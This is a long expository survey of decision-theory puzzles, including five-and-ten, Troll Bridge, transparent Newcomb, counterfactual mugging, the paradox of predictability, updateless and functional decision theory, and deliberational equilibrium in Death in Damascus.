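In the table, "published" marks a verdict that a proposal's author or another writer on the problem has given, and "derived" marks one that follows from applying the proposal's rule to the problem.

| Method | Five-and-ten problem | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the action | Takes the $10 (derived) | Crosses (published) |
| Intervene on the algorithm's output | Takes the $10 (derived) | Crosses (published), provided PA's consistency stays fixed (derived) |
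| Trust the shorter proof | Takes the $10 in the simple universe (published), but has no clear answer if "I take the $5" is an axiom (derived) | Expects an explosion and stays (published) |
| Put a substitute in the agent's slot | Takes the $10 (published) | Crosses if it can use probabilities; otherwise follows its default (derived) |
| Permissive subjective counterfactuals | May take either bill (derived) | Can cross (published) |

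The verdicts for intervention depend on someone having already supplied the right graph or slot. The permissive theory does not require this, but it can fail on the easier problem.

### Finding the agent and its copies

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) shows what can go wrong when a programmer specifies in advance where the agent appears in a program. Nesov writes Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent once, to make the choice. To fill the opaque box, the program calls a predictor that has different code from the agent but always gives the same output. An agent that varies only the explicit call to itself will treat the prediction as fixed, so it will take both boxes and get $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000.

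An agent that looked only for exact copies of its code would miss this predictor. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm when it is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Imperfect copies are harder still. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent can discover this only if its graph includes both the link to the opponent and the source of randomness. Many real opponents would instead use a rough model of the agent, which has no obvious place in the graph.

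Nesov answers that the agent should work out these links for itself. It can start from the code of the whole universe, without being told where it is in that code, and prove what follows from each of its possible outputs. If it can prove that the predictor's output equals its own, it can work out what each choice yields, as Slepnev's agent did. Soares and Fallenstein see the same advantage in proof-based UDT, since any proof about the outcome has to identify the agent's copies along the way.

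But this answer brings back conditionals with false antecedents. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low, for a payoff of 1, when Med would pay 2 and High would pay 3. They use proof-based UDT to identify the program's best action. PA can prove that the program does not choose Med, so it can also prove that if the program chooses Med, the payoff is 3. If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

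When the procedure evaluates itself, its search order protects it from this mistake much as a chicken rule would. Troll Bridge exploits that protection. Intervention avoids the false conditionals but needs a map of the agent's copies, while proof search finds the copies but can give wrong results about what they would do. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that neither approach is satisfactory. They hope that a better theory of uncertainty about logic will help, and note that researchers have managed something like recognising copies in a few restricted settings.

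### Ruling out bad counterfactuals

Subjective counterfactuals do not need a map, but the permissive rule excludes very little. For example, it allows an agent to believe that taking the $10 bill would pay nothing, so that it always takes the $5 and never tests that belief.

Demski replies that a sensible agent will sometimes experiment for what it might learn. Suppose the program assigns a 10% chance that the $10 bill pays $10 and a 90% chance that it pays nothing. Trying it once is worth $1 on average, $4 less than taking the $5. If the trial succeeds, the program gains an extra $5 in every later round, so before the trial this gain is worth an expected $0.50 per round. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if more than eight rounds remain after it. A program that is certain the bill is worthless has no reason to try it. Demski still prefers this approach to forced exploration, because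 an agent that tries everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

He also thinks the permissive theory allows too much because it leaves agents open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept but that together guarantee it a loss. He claims he can construct one against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. His preferred, restrictive theory would make the two kinds of expectation converge as the agent gains experience, without forcing them to agree in every hypothetical case. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent should learn to take the $10 once it has tried both bills often enough. At the bridge, it could still value crossing at 10 inside the Löbian argument.

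It is not clear what rule would produce this convergence. Demski tests the permissive theory on a repeated Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. Under one hypothesis, the prediction is fixed. If the agent thinks it is 50% likely to take one box, then one box is worth $5 and both are worth $6. Under a rival hypothesis, the prediction depends on the choice, so one box is worth $10 and both are worth $1. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. The rival hypothesis gave the correct value for one box, but the first now implies that both boxes would have paid $11. The agent never observes that alternative, so a bet that it would pay $1 is probably lost for good. Experience may therefore never correct the dominant hypothesis.

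One possible solution is to settle bets only on the action the agent takes and refund all the others. The rival hypothesis would then profit from its accurate predictions. Ordinary conditional bets already work this way, but their prices respond to proofs, so the troll's argument would apply again. Demski wants a new kind of conditional bet whose price can stay unaffected by a proof that crossing is bad if crossing has never turned out badly. He had not worked out how to construct one.

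These bets would probably need the chicken rule again, because refunded bets give no usable value to an action with probability 0. Demski thinks the rule would be less dangerous here. If the agent crossed despite a proof that crossing was bad, the reason might be either the chicken rule or the favourable price of its bets, so the proof could no longer rely on the assumption that the agent had crossed for a bad reason.

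## Choosing a response to a revealed prediction

When an agent hears a forecast of its action from someone else, its reaction helps determine whether the forecast is true, a problem that deduction alone does not create. For example, a program that takes whichever of the two bills it is told it will take makes either forecast come true. We therefore need to know which forecasts can be true given how the agent reacts, as well as which action is best after each one.

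### Four ways to react

Suppose the agent has two actions, A and B, and a predictor announces one of them before the agent acts. A response policy is then a function f from announcements to actions. An announcement P is accurate if the agent does P after hearing it, that is, if P = f(P). There are four such functions:

| Policy | After hearing "A" | After hearing "B" | Accurate announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
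| Always A | A | A | 1 ("A") |
| Always B | B | B | 1 ("B") |
| Comply | A | B | 2 |
| Defy | B | A | 0 |

Suppose a predictor announces whether an agent will take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and keeps whichever bill the agent leaves. If the agent always does what the predictor announces, the predictor announces the $5 and keeps the $10. Its prediction is accurate, but it has in effect made the agent's choice. If the agent instead takes the $10 regardless of the announcement, it gets $10, and the predictor can be accurate only by announcing the $10.

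Defiance only partly protects the agent. A predictor that must be accurate can't announce any prediction to a defiant agent, but one that can be wrong can announce that the agent will take the $10, and the agent will then take the $5.

### The paradox of predictability

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that an agent set on defying predictions shows human behaviour to be unpredictable in principle. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives a simpler version of the puzzle. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the state at one time fix the state at every later time, so it seems that a predictor with complete information and unlimited computing power could foresee everything. But such a universe could also contain a voter who always does the opposite of what she is told she will do.

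The voter must choose 0 or 1. At a set time before the vote, the predictor must write down a prediction P, either 0 or 1, and show it to her. The prediction is accurate if P = A, where A is her vote. The voter always votes the opposite of the prediction, so A = not-P. An accurate prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which has no solution.

A programmer can easily write a program that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, so the puzzle doesn't depend on free will or on anything special about minds. More knowledge doesn't help the predictor either. Suppose it writes 0 whenever it can't find an accurate answer. The voter will then vote 1, and anyone who knows both rules, including the predictor, can work this out in advance. But writing 1 instead would also be inaccurate, because she would then vote 0.

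Some of Scriven's critics thought the outcome depended on who could calculate faster. The predictor could secretly revise its forecast to account for the voter's reaction, the voter could anticipate the revision, and so on until one of them ran out of time. Rummens and Cuypers rule out this race by giving the predictor a deadline that leaves the voter time to react. Without the deadline, a fast enough predictor could wait until the voter could no longer change her vote, but that would hardly count as predicting it.

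### Goldman's book and Askell's machine

Alvin Goldman described a case in 1968 that seems to go the other way, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012). Goldman imagines finding an old library book that records his whole life, correctly as far as he can check. At 3:03 he turns to the entry for 18 minutes later, which reads "He is reading this sentence". He decides to refute the book by not reading that sentence at that time, and closes it. Later he opens it at an earlier passage, which seems safe, and loses himself in memories. When he next looks at the clock, it is 3:21. He misremembers the entry as being for 3:19, so he believes he has refuted the book. He leafs through it to make sure and happens to read the sentence while it is still 3:21, the time the entry gives.

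Goldman thought the story showed only that a determined world could contain accurate predictions of people's acts and still look much like ours, so our world may be determined too.

The man in the story intends to defy the book, but a response policy consists of what an agent would do, whatever it intends. Because he misremembers the time, at least one entry can be accurate. With a better memory, he might have made that impossible. Broadview Press' *15.7 Free Will* (2011) uses a more reliably contrary reader, Fred Schmidlap, for whom no correct book of this kind can exist. A psychologist could still predict the colour of Fred's socks and keep the prediction secret. Less contrary people could read correct books about themselves, as long as reading an entry didn't cause them to falsify it.

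Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a case in which no prediction shown to the subject can be accurate, even by luck. A machine predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see the prediction. Bob, a new test subject, does anything he is told he has less than a 50% chance of doing, and refrains from anything he is told he has a 50% or higher chance of doing. The researchers decide to show him the machine's prediction. Giving a probability instead of a flat forecast doesn't make the prediction accurate, because Bob's rule covers every probability the machine could give.

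Askell finds that three assumptions conflict: that some process can accurately predict every process, that another process always departs from the prediction it receives, and that someone can run the two together. Other puzzles about self-reference have the same structure. Mathematicians respond to the halting problem by giving up the universal predictor, while most people respond to the grandfather paradox by denying that a time traveller could kill his own grandfather. Askell finds it implausible that Bob would be unable to react against another party's forecast. She also finds it unsatisfying to suppose that the machine would happen to break down whenever the researchers tried the experiment.

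She claims that full information may not be enough to predict a free agent, but thinks this may not be very worrying, since the prediction affects the action it predicts. She also sees no fallacy in Bob's reasoning if he enjoys proving forecasts wrong. His enjoyment makes the forecast relevant to what he should do.

### Why the predictor fails

Rummens and Cuypers trace the failure to the predictor's place in the world. Let U₀ be the initial state of the universe, and let g and h be the functions by which the laws determine the prediction P and the action A. An observer outside the universe makes a prediction P*, which affects nothing inside it. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, and its prediction is a physical event. The two face different sets of equations:

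| Outside observer | Embedded predictor |
|---|---|
| P = g(U₀) | P = g(U₀) |
| A = h(U₀) | A = h(U₀) |
| P* = A | P = A |

The outside observer has three equations for three unknowns and can always set P* to the right value. The embedded predictor has three equations but only two unknowns, P and A. The laws already fix both, so requiring them to match adds a condition that may not hold.

This explains why an embedded predictor has no guarantee of being accurate, but not why it fails with one agent and not another, because a compliant agent produces the same surplus of equations and makes every announcement true. Most possible policies leave at least one accurate announcement. With two actions, only one policy in four leaves none. With three actions, 8 in 27 leave none, and the share stays below 37% however many actions there are. This count doesn't support Rummens and Cuypers, who treat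 the compliant agent as exceptional and think that P = f(P) generally has no solution. They reasonably call the existence of an entire book of life a "quirky exception", since that is much more demanding: every entry the reader consults must still be true after it is read.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, first argues that determinism gives us no reason to expect a perfect predictor inside the world, because only the total state of the universe fixes the future, and no part of the universe can know that state. Suppose a predictor beside a machine wants to know what the machine will do in an hour. Since influences can travel at the speed of light, the answer may depend on anything now happening within the distance light covers in an hour. Information from the edge of that region will take the full hour to arrive.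 In Newton's physics, which sets no limit on speed, the predictor would have to know that its list of relevant objects left nothing out, and no collection of local facts can establish that.

This argument gives a reason not to expect a perfect predictor, but it can't explain why prediction fails in the simplest cases. Someone who has written a two-line defiant program knows everything relevant about it and still can't give it an accurate forecast of its output. Ismael explains such cases as interference, because the past can affect the program's output only through the forecast, so the forecaster supplies the input that makes the forecast wrong.

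Her shortest example is a machine that must answer whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct. If the question is instead what answer it is about to display, any answer is correct, so the machine can pick whichever one has the effects it prefers. A predictor facing a compliant agent has the same freedom.

Victor Gijsbers offered a third diagnosis in 2021. According to *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens 2022), he constructed an undecidable case and claimed that undecidability underlies every version of the paradox. Rummens accepts the construction but rejects the general claim, because some versions are fully decidable. The voter case supports Rummens because, once the predictor has a rule for what to write when it finds no accurate answer, anyone can calculate both the forecast and the vote. The predictor may even have the correct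 answer in its memory, but revealing that answer would make it false.

The cases therefore limit what an embedded predictor can announce without limiting what it can know. If some agents can hear an announcement and defy it, no predictor can guarantee an accurate announcement to every agent. The limit can also apply without an announcement, as in Scriven's own version, where the agent works out the prediction from the same information and then acts against it.

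None of this counts against determinism. Scriven inferred that the available information must be false or incomplete, but the voter's action still follows from the laws and the initial state. The cases don't support determinism either, since they assume it. The idea of an outside observer may be too unclear to help settle whether determinism is true, and Rummens suggests in his reply to Gijsbers that it might be best to drop the idea.

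Rummens and Cuypers also deny that unpredictability amounts to freedom. A simple machine built to do the opposite of whatever is predicted is unpredictable in this sense without being free, and a man may freely help his neighbour mend a shed even though everyone expected him to. They think people have "take-it-or-leave-it control", which lets them accept some revealed predictions and reject others. Someone might go along with a forecast until she learns that the forecaster is using it to manipulate her. Her response policy then depends on what she knows about the forecaster as well as on the forecast.

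### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the agent sees their contents before choosing, and the contents reveal the prediction. The small box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty.

A policy now has to specify what the agent does in two cases, when it sees that the large box is full and when it sees that it is empty. The table gives each policy's payoff with a perfect predictor, and its average payoff with a predictor that is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

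| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Perfect predictor | 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take it alone | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take the large box alone | $0 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The second policy is best, though it ties with the first if the predictor is perfect. An agent that sees an empty box gains nothing by leaving the small one, because the predictor considered only what the agent would do if it saw a full box. Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* mistakenly describes UDT as leaving the small box even when the large one is empty, and a commenter corrects it for this reason.

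The wording of the predictor's rule also prevents the paradox from returning. If the predictor instead had to fill the large box exactly when the agent would take it alone, the second policy would behave like the compliant agent. Either state of the box would be consistent, so the predictor could choose whether the agent got $1,000,000 or $1,000. The third policy would behave like the defiant agent, and neither state would be consistent. The actual rule avoids both problems because it depends only on what the agent would do after one particular observation, and every policy specifies exactly one action for that observation.

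CDT recommends taking both boxes when the large one is full, for the same reason as in the standard problem. EDT recommends the same if the predictor can err, because once an agent has seen the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there. Agents that follow either theory will therefore nearly always find the large box empty and leave with $1,000.

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees that the large box is full can deduce that it will take only that box, because the predictor would have left it empty if the agent were going to take both. EDT then can't assign a value to taking both, since that action has probability 0. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* recounts one response, which is that a theorist must set aside some of the information before there is anything to decide, because only one action fits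 the full description. The post's author has since come to doubt that this is the best way to frame the problem.

The agent still has a policy to choose, even if only one action is consistent with what it sees. The predictor worked out what the agent's decision procedure returns for the input "the large box is full". The procedure has an output for that input whether or not the agent ever receives it. If the output were "take both", the box would be empty. The agent's knowledge of its action therefore depends on how its procedure selects a response, so it can't use that knowledge instead of selecting one.

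By contrast, an agent that finds the large box empty learns that it would have taken both boxes if that box had been full, but it doesn't learn what it will do now. It can still choose between $0 and $1,000.

### Updateless decision theory

An agent using UDT chooses a policy. Wei Dai set out the first version of the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in August 2009. He treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure, perhaps in several places. The agent considers how the program would run for each output the procedure might return. The theory is called updateless because the agent still takes into account possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

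This first version chose an output only for the input the agent had actually received, which can fail when the responses to different inputs must fit together. Suppose two copies of an agent learn that they are number 1 and number 2, and win a prize only if they take different bills. Either arrangement would do, but a copy that considers only its own input has no way to tell which one the other copy is following. Dai revised the theory in 2010 to choose a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised rule as follows:

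EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a way the world might go, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E, supposing it follows f. Without using its input X, the agent finds the policy f* with the highest sum of M(f, E)U(E) over all E. It then responds to X with f*(X).

If the predictor keeps the leftover bill and makes only accurate announcements, an agent that complies gets $5, because the predictor picks the announcement. An agent that always takes the $5 also gets $5, and one that always takes the $10 gets $10. A defiant agent hears no announcement, so its payoff depends on what it does without one, but it can't get more than $10. A UDT agent can therefore settle on always taking the $10. If it heard "you will take the $5", it would take the $10 anyway and the forecast would be false. It never has to accept a forecast that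 gives an action probability 0 and then calculate that action's value.

The theory handles knowledge gained by deduction less well. An agent that can read its own code may be able to prove which policy it will choose. It then has to work out what would happen if it followed a policy that its code rules out, so the difficulty with the $10 bill recurs for policies instead of actions. The agent depends on M for the answer. Dai assigns this work to a "mathematical intuition" and lists it as an open problem.

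*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, similarly objects that FDT asks the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not return. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this situation. Such agents could exist, so this supposition is not mathematically false. But it may contradict what a program knows from reading its own code, and the program would then have to set that knowledge aside when making the supposition.

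### Paying after the facts are known

The main objection to UDT is that it requires agents to pay for benefits they already know they won't get. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the standard example, counterfactual mugging, to a March 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov. In this example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

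In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, and the predictor is always right, it ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. UDT therefore recommends paying, even though an agent that has seen heads knows it will get nothing in return.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a case with higher stakes. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. A predictor has put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and has left the box empty if it predicted that she would take Left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She can see the bomb in Left. Taking Right is safe but leaves her slightly worse off. FDT recommends Left, even though taking it will burn her to death.

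UDT gives the same answer as FDT here. A person whose policy is to take Left faces a bomb only if the predictor errs. Even if she values her life at a trillion dollars, the expected cost of that risk is a trillionth of a dollar, which is less than almost any price for taking Right. Critics accept this calculation but object that she knows she is now in the one case where the policy kills her.

Defenders reply that the agent's own earlier judgement favours the policy. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that, in counterfactual mugging, agents that refuse to pay after heads would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Such agents have a reason to change their decision procedures before the coin lands.

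Some philosophers think the two sides are answering different questions, since UDT looks for the best policy and the other theories look for the best action. Demski rejects this view in *Coherent Care*. He distinguishes advising an agent that is already in a situation from designing an agent and then seeing how it fares. A designer judges a procedure by its average result, and paying gives a better average. He adds that an agent consists of many decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't make one decision work against the others.

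Schwarz argues that someone who commits herself to taking one box turns her future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan but no longer makes a decision. If he is right, the value of the plan doesn't show that the later act is a rational choice. The designer's test seems decisive for someone writing a program who will receive the average result. It is much less convincing for the person looking at the bomb, and the examples don't show which of these two people a theory of rational choice should serve.

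Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes that choosing by policy and choosing after updating give the same results in normal cases. The results differ when the payoff depends on what the agent would have done after an observation it never made. Choosing by policy also lets updateless agents resist simple blackmail, since a blackmailer who foresees that an agent would refuse has less reason to threaten it.

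### What the earlier agent must foresee

An agent can choose a policy in advance only for observations it has considered. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that an EDT agent trying to commit itself must fully understand the situation, and get a chance to commit, before it sees the boxes. An agent that first hears the rules while looking at the boxes is too late. In the post's example, the agent can commit by putting $1,001 in escrow, which it recovers only if it takes one box. Taking both boxes when both are full would then leave it with $999,999, less than the $1,000,000 it gets from the large box alone.

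Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent can calculate after an observation what it would have chosen beforehand, so it doesn't need to have actually committed in advance. But the calculation requires a prior, the set of probabilities the agent held, or should have held, before observing anything. If the prior assigns zero probability to a predictor whose prediction depends on how the agent would respond to a full box, taking both boxes appears to gain the agent an extra $1,000 at no cost.

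The result can also change with small differences in the prior. Suppose a second kind of predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full, and the agent can't tell which kind it faces. The agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. If both predictors are perfect and equally likely, taking the large box alone when it is full yields $500,500 on average and taking both yields $501,000, so the agent should take both. If the original kind has a probability of 51%, the averages are $510,490 and $491,000, so the agent should take the large box alone.

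*Coherent Care* counts the need for a prior as a drawback of UDT. CDT and EDT work from the agent's present beliefs, although CDT also needs causal information. UDT instead starts from a prior, and it is unclear how much mathematics that prior should include. For example, the predictor in counterfactual mugging could use the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and ask for $100 if the digit is even. A UDT agent pays if its prior gives a 50% chance that the digit is even, but refuses if the prior already includes the fact that it is even, because paying could then never have brought in the $10,000.

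Demski also worries about agents that acquire new concepts, because an earlier prior may be unable to describe what the agent later observes. He suggests storing the prior with the agent's current beliefs, so that the agent could extend both when it learns new concepts. The agent would then need less foresight, but it would need a rule for deciding what its earlier self would have thought about possibilities that self could not have described.

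## Whether beliefs and choices settle on each other

An agent can get evidence about its own action from deliberating, even if it never hears a forecast. As one option starts to look better, the agent has more reason to expect to take it. If something in its surroundings depends on a prediction of its action, this expectation also changes its beliefs about those surroundings, which may make the other option look better. The agent's beliefs and choice may eventually become consistent with each other, or they may keep changing.

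### Ratifiable actions

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a test for a settled choice. The agent supposes that it has made a final decision to take an action, works out what this implies about the world, and checks whether the action still has the highest expected value.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that has decided to take one box is 99% sure that the million is there. Given that belief, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $991,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If the agent has instead decided to take both boxes, one box is worth $10,000 to it and both are worth $11,000, so taking both is ratifiable. Jeffrey used the ratifiability test to defend EDT, which otherwise recommends taking one box.

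To make this comparison, an agent using EDT has to calculate the value of taking both boxes given that it has decided to take one. If it is certain to do whatever it decides, that combination has probability 0 and the formula gives 0/0 again. Jeffrey therefore had to allow some chance that an agent fails to carry out its decision.

### Paying to leave Damascus

Death in Damascus has no ratifiable action. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that a cost for travelling makes the problem asymmetric, which separates the theories more clearly. Suppose Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth 10, and the journey to Aleppo costs 1:

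| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Man stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Man goes to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let q be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Death never errs, so q is also his credence that Death will be waiting there. CDT treats Death's location as fixed and gives these values:

- going to Aleppo: 9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q
- staying in Damascus: 10q

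Going and staying have equal value under CDT when q = 0.45. If the man becomes certain that he will go, then q = 1, going is worth −1 and staying is worth 10, so CDT recommends staying. If he becomes certain that he will stay, then q = 0, going is worth 9 and staying is worth 0, so CDT recommends going.

EDT recommends Damascus throughout. If he goes, he dies and has paid for the journey, so going is worth −1. If he stays, he dies without paying, so staying is worth 0. These values don't change as he grows more confident, unless he becomes certain that he will stay, in which case the value of going is undefined.

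Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, makes the same qualification about EDT. EDT avoids regret in such cases if agents can condition on actions to which they assign credence 0 and if reaching a decision tells them only what they will do. Otherwise, an EDT agent may also regret its decision as soon as it makes it.

### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Brian Skyrms modelled this back-and-forth as a step-by-step process, most fully in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent starts undecided, with some credence that it will take each action. It calculates what each action is worth, revises those credences, adjusts its other beliefs to match, and calculates again. Its beliefs about what accompanies each action usually stay the same. The man in Damascus, for example, always thinks that if he goes to Aleppo, Death will be there.

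Each revision compares the value of each action with the status quo, which is the average value of the actions weighted by the agent's current credences. Skyrms considers revision rules that "seek the good". Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives two conditions for such a rule: it raises the credence of an action only if that action is worth more than the status quo, and it raises the total credence of all such actions if there are any. Every rule of this kind stops changing the credences at the same points, called deliberational equilibria, where no action is worth more than the status quo.

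One such rule adapts a formula from the game theorist John Nash. Let cov(A) be the amount by which action A beats the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. The agent's new credence in A is then

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov)

where the sum runs over all the actions, and a larger k means more cautious revision. Suppose the man starts with q = 0.2. Going is worth 7 and staying is worth 2, so the status quo is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3, and going beats it by 4. With k = 10, q rises to 6/14, or about 0.43. With k = 1, it rises to 4.2/5 = 0.84, well past the tie, and staying now looks much better.

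| Revisions made | q if k = 10 | q if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The cautious man settles at the tie, while the hasty one keeps swinging between about 0.10 and 0.88. According to Armendt, deliberation that seeks the good always converges in Death in Damascus if the agent revises continuously. An agent that revises in separate steps may oscillate, but it will still converge if its revisions shrink suitably over time. In Newcomb's problem a CDT agent does not oscillate, because growing more confident that it will take both boxes never makes taking one box look better.

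Arntzenius proves that an equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many actions and situations and the update rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the agent's credences produce only small changes in the updated credences. His proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable space to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The proof doesn't cover a predictor that pays only agents whose final credences are all strictly between 0 and 1, because the reward jumps when a credence reaches 0 or 1. Arntzenius thinks no physical system could implement such a predictor, because the laws of nature are probably continuous.

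An equilibrium may exist but not be stable enough for deliberation to reach it. Armendt warns that stability is not guaranteed when there are more than two options. Schwarz adds that the existence result depends on how the theorist represents indecision. It holds in Skyrms's models but fails in some others.

### Whether a rational agent must wait for equilibrium

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that cases of this kind refute CDT. In one of them, which Arntzenius discusses, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. He is 1% confident that he is a psychopath, but 90% confident of it on the supposition that he presses. By his initial beliefs, CDT values pressing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it recommends pressing. Egan considers it irrational to choose an option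 that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, and Johnny expects pressing to do so once he has decided to press.

James Joyce replies that Johnny stops deliberating too soon. As Armendt reports his view, an agent must use all the relevant evidence it can get without giving anything up before it decides, and Johnny's growing inclination to press the button is such evidence. On this view, CDT's real recommendation is the one it gives at equilibrium. Schwarz also thinks critics attack a theory nobody holds when they describe CDT as telling people to act on the beliefs they had before deliberating.

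Arntzenius reaches a similar conclusion from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He thinks an ideally rational agent is already in equilibrium and treats the step-by-step process only as a way to show that one exists. If there are several equilibria, the agent should be in the one with the highest value. Johnny's two options are equally good when he is 1/11, or about 9%, confident that he is a psychopath, and therefore about 10% confident that he will press the button. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pressing would still be worth 1 more than not pressing.)

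EDT breaks the same maxim in a different way. In Arntzenius's example, Mary faces a small Newcomb problem with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other. The predictor is 90% reliable, so EDT values taking only the second box at $9 and taking both at $2. Mary types her choice, then sees what the boxes contain before anyone carries out her instruction. If she isn't quite sure what she typed, she will wish she had asked for both whatever she sees, because both together contain $1 more than the second alone. She can foresee this before she types.

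Armendt doesn't think an agent must reach equilibrium. He holds that CDT gives the right advice for the agent's current beliefs, and that the advice changes when those beliefs do. In his objection, Egan applies the advice for Johnny's initial beliefs to his revised ones. If Johnny deliberated further, his new reluctance to press the button would be evidence that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing would look better again. Armendt sees no reason to stop exactly where refraining looks best. Deliberation also takes time, so acting before equilibrium can be rational, and he expects Joyce to agree when the disadvantages of further thought are large enough.

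These replies defend CDT against the charge of giving bad advice by its own standard, but they don't support Egan's judgement that pressing the button is wrong. All of them allow Johnny to press it in some circumstances, and at equilibrium pressing is as good as not pressing.

### Choosing between tied actions

At q = 0.45, both cities have a value of 4.5 under CDT, so the man has no reason to prefer one. Joyce and Armendt say he should just pick one. William Harper suggested in 1986 that he could randomise, since in the symmetric version a 50–50 mixture is ratifiable even though neither city is. Paul Weirich had already described a version of the case in which Death would notice a coin toss and find the man wherever he was.

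Arntzenius understands a mixed decision as the credences an agent has in its possible actions when it finishes deliberating, such as 45% in going and 55% in staying. He rejects the idea that the agent sets a chance device to those odds, because people rarely have such devices and having one would add options to the problem. He admits that his view is odd, since it makes decision theory about which credences to have rather than which actions to take. Armendt leaves open how those credences relate to the action that follows.

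A program's code has to produce an action even when the options are tied. Suppose its designer adds the rule "if the options are tied, stay". If the program can read this rule, then once it reaches the tie, it can deduce that it will stay. Its credence in going then falls to 0, so going is worth 9 and the options are no longer tied. The equilibrium therefore holds only if the program can't predict how it will break the tie.

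The tied value of 4.5 is also misleading when the predictor is perfect. A man who goes to Aleppo with probability 0.45, and whom Death always finds, gets an average of 0.45 × (−1) + 0.55 × 0 = −0.45. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected value in many of the cases at issue, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal.

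Arif Ahmed's 2014 counterexample is also a problem for Joyce. Suppose a merchant will sell the man a coin for 0.1, and Death can't predict how it will land. If he tosses the coin to choose his city, he has an even chance of surviving, so he can expect 5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.4 after paying for the coin and, half the time, for the journey. But whatever he believes about Death's location, CDT's values for the two cities add up to 9, so one of them is always at least 4.5. Since that is more than 4.4, he never buys the coin, and Death finds him.

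*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Ahmed's case against Joyce's extension of CDT. It concludes that CDT considers too few hypotheses about what depends on what, and proposes FDT instead. If changing the output of the man's decision procedure also changes Death's prediction, then going is worth −1, staying 0, and buying the coin 4.4. EDT gives the same values, so both theories recommend buying the coin.

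### Learners in an environment that responds to their policy

An agent can face the same instability without thinking about itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn from rewards when those rewards depend on both the program's action and its policy, which is the probability it gives each action in each situation. In the paper's motivating example, a self-driving car is tested by having it drive carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers treat it the same every day, and caution looks worthwhile. But if everyone knows that the car always drives carefully, other drivers may cut in front of it, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

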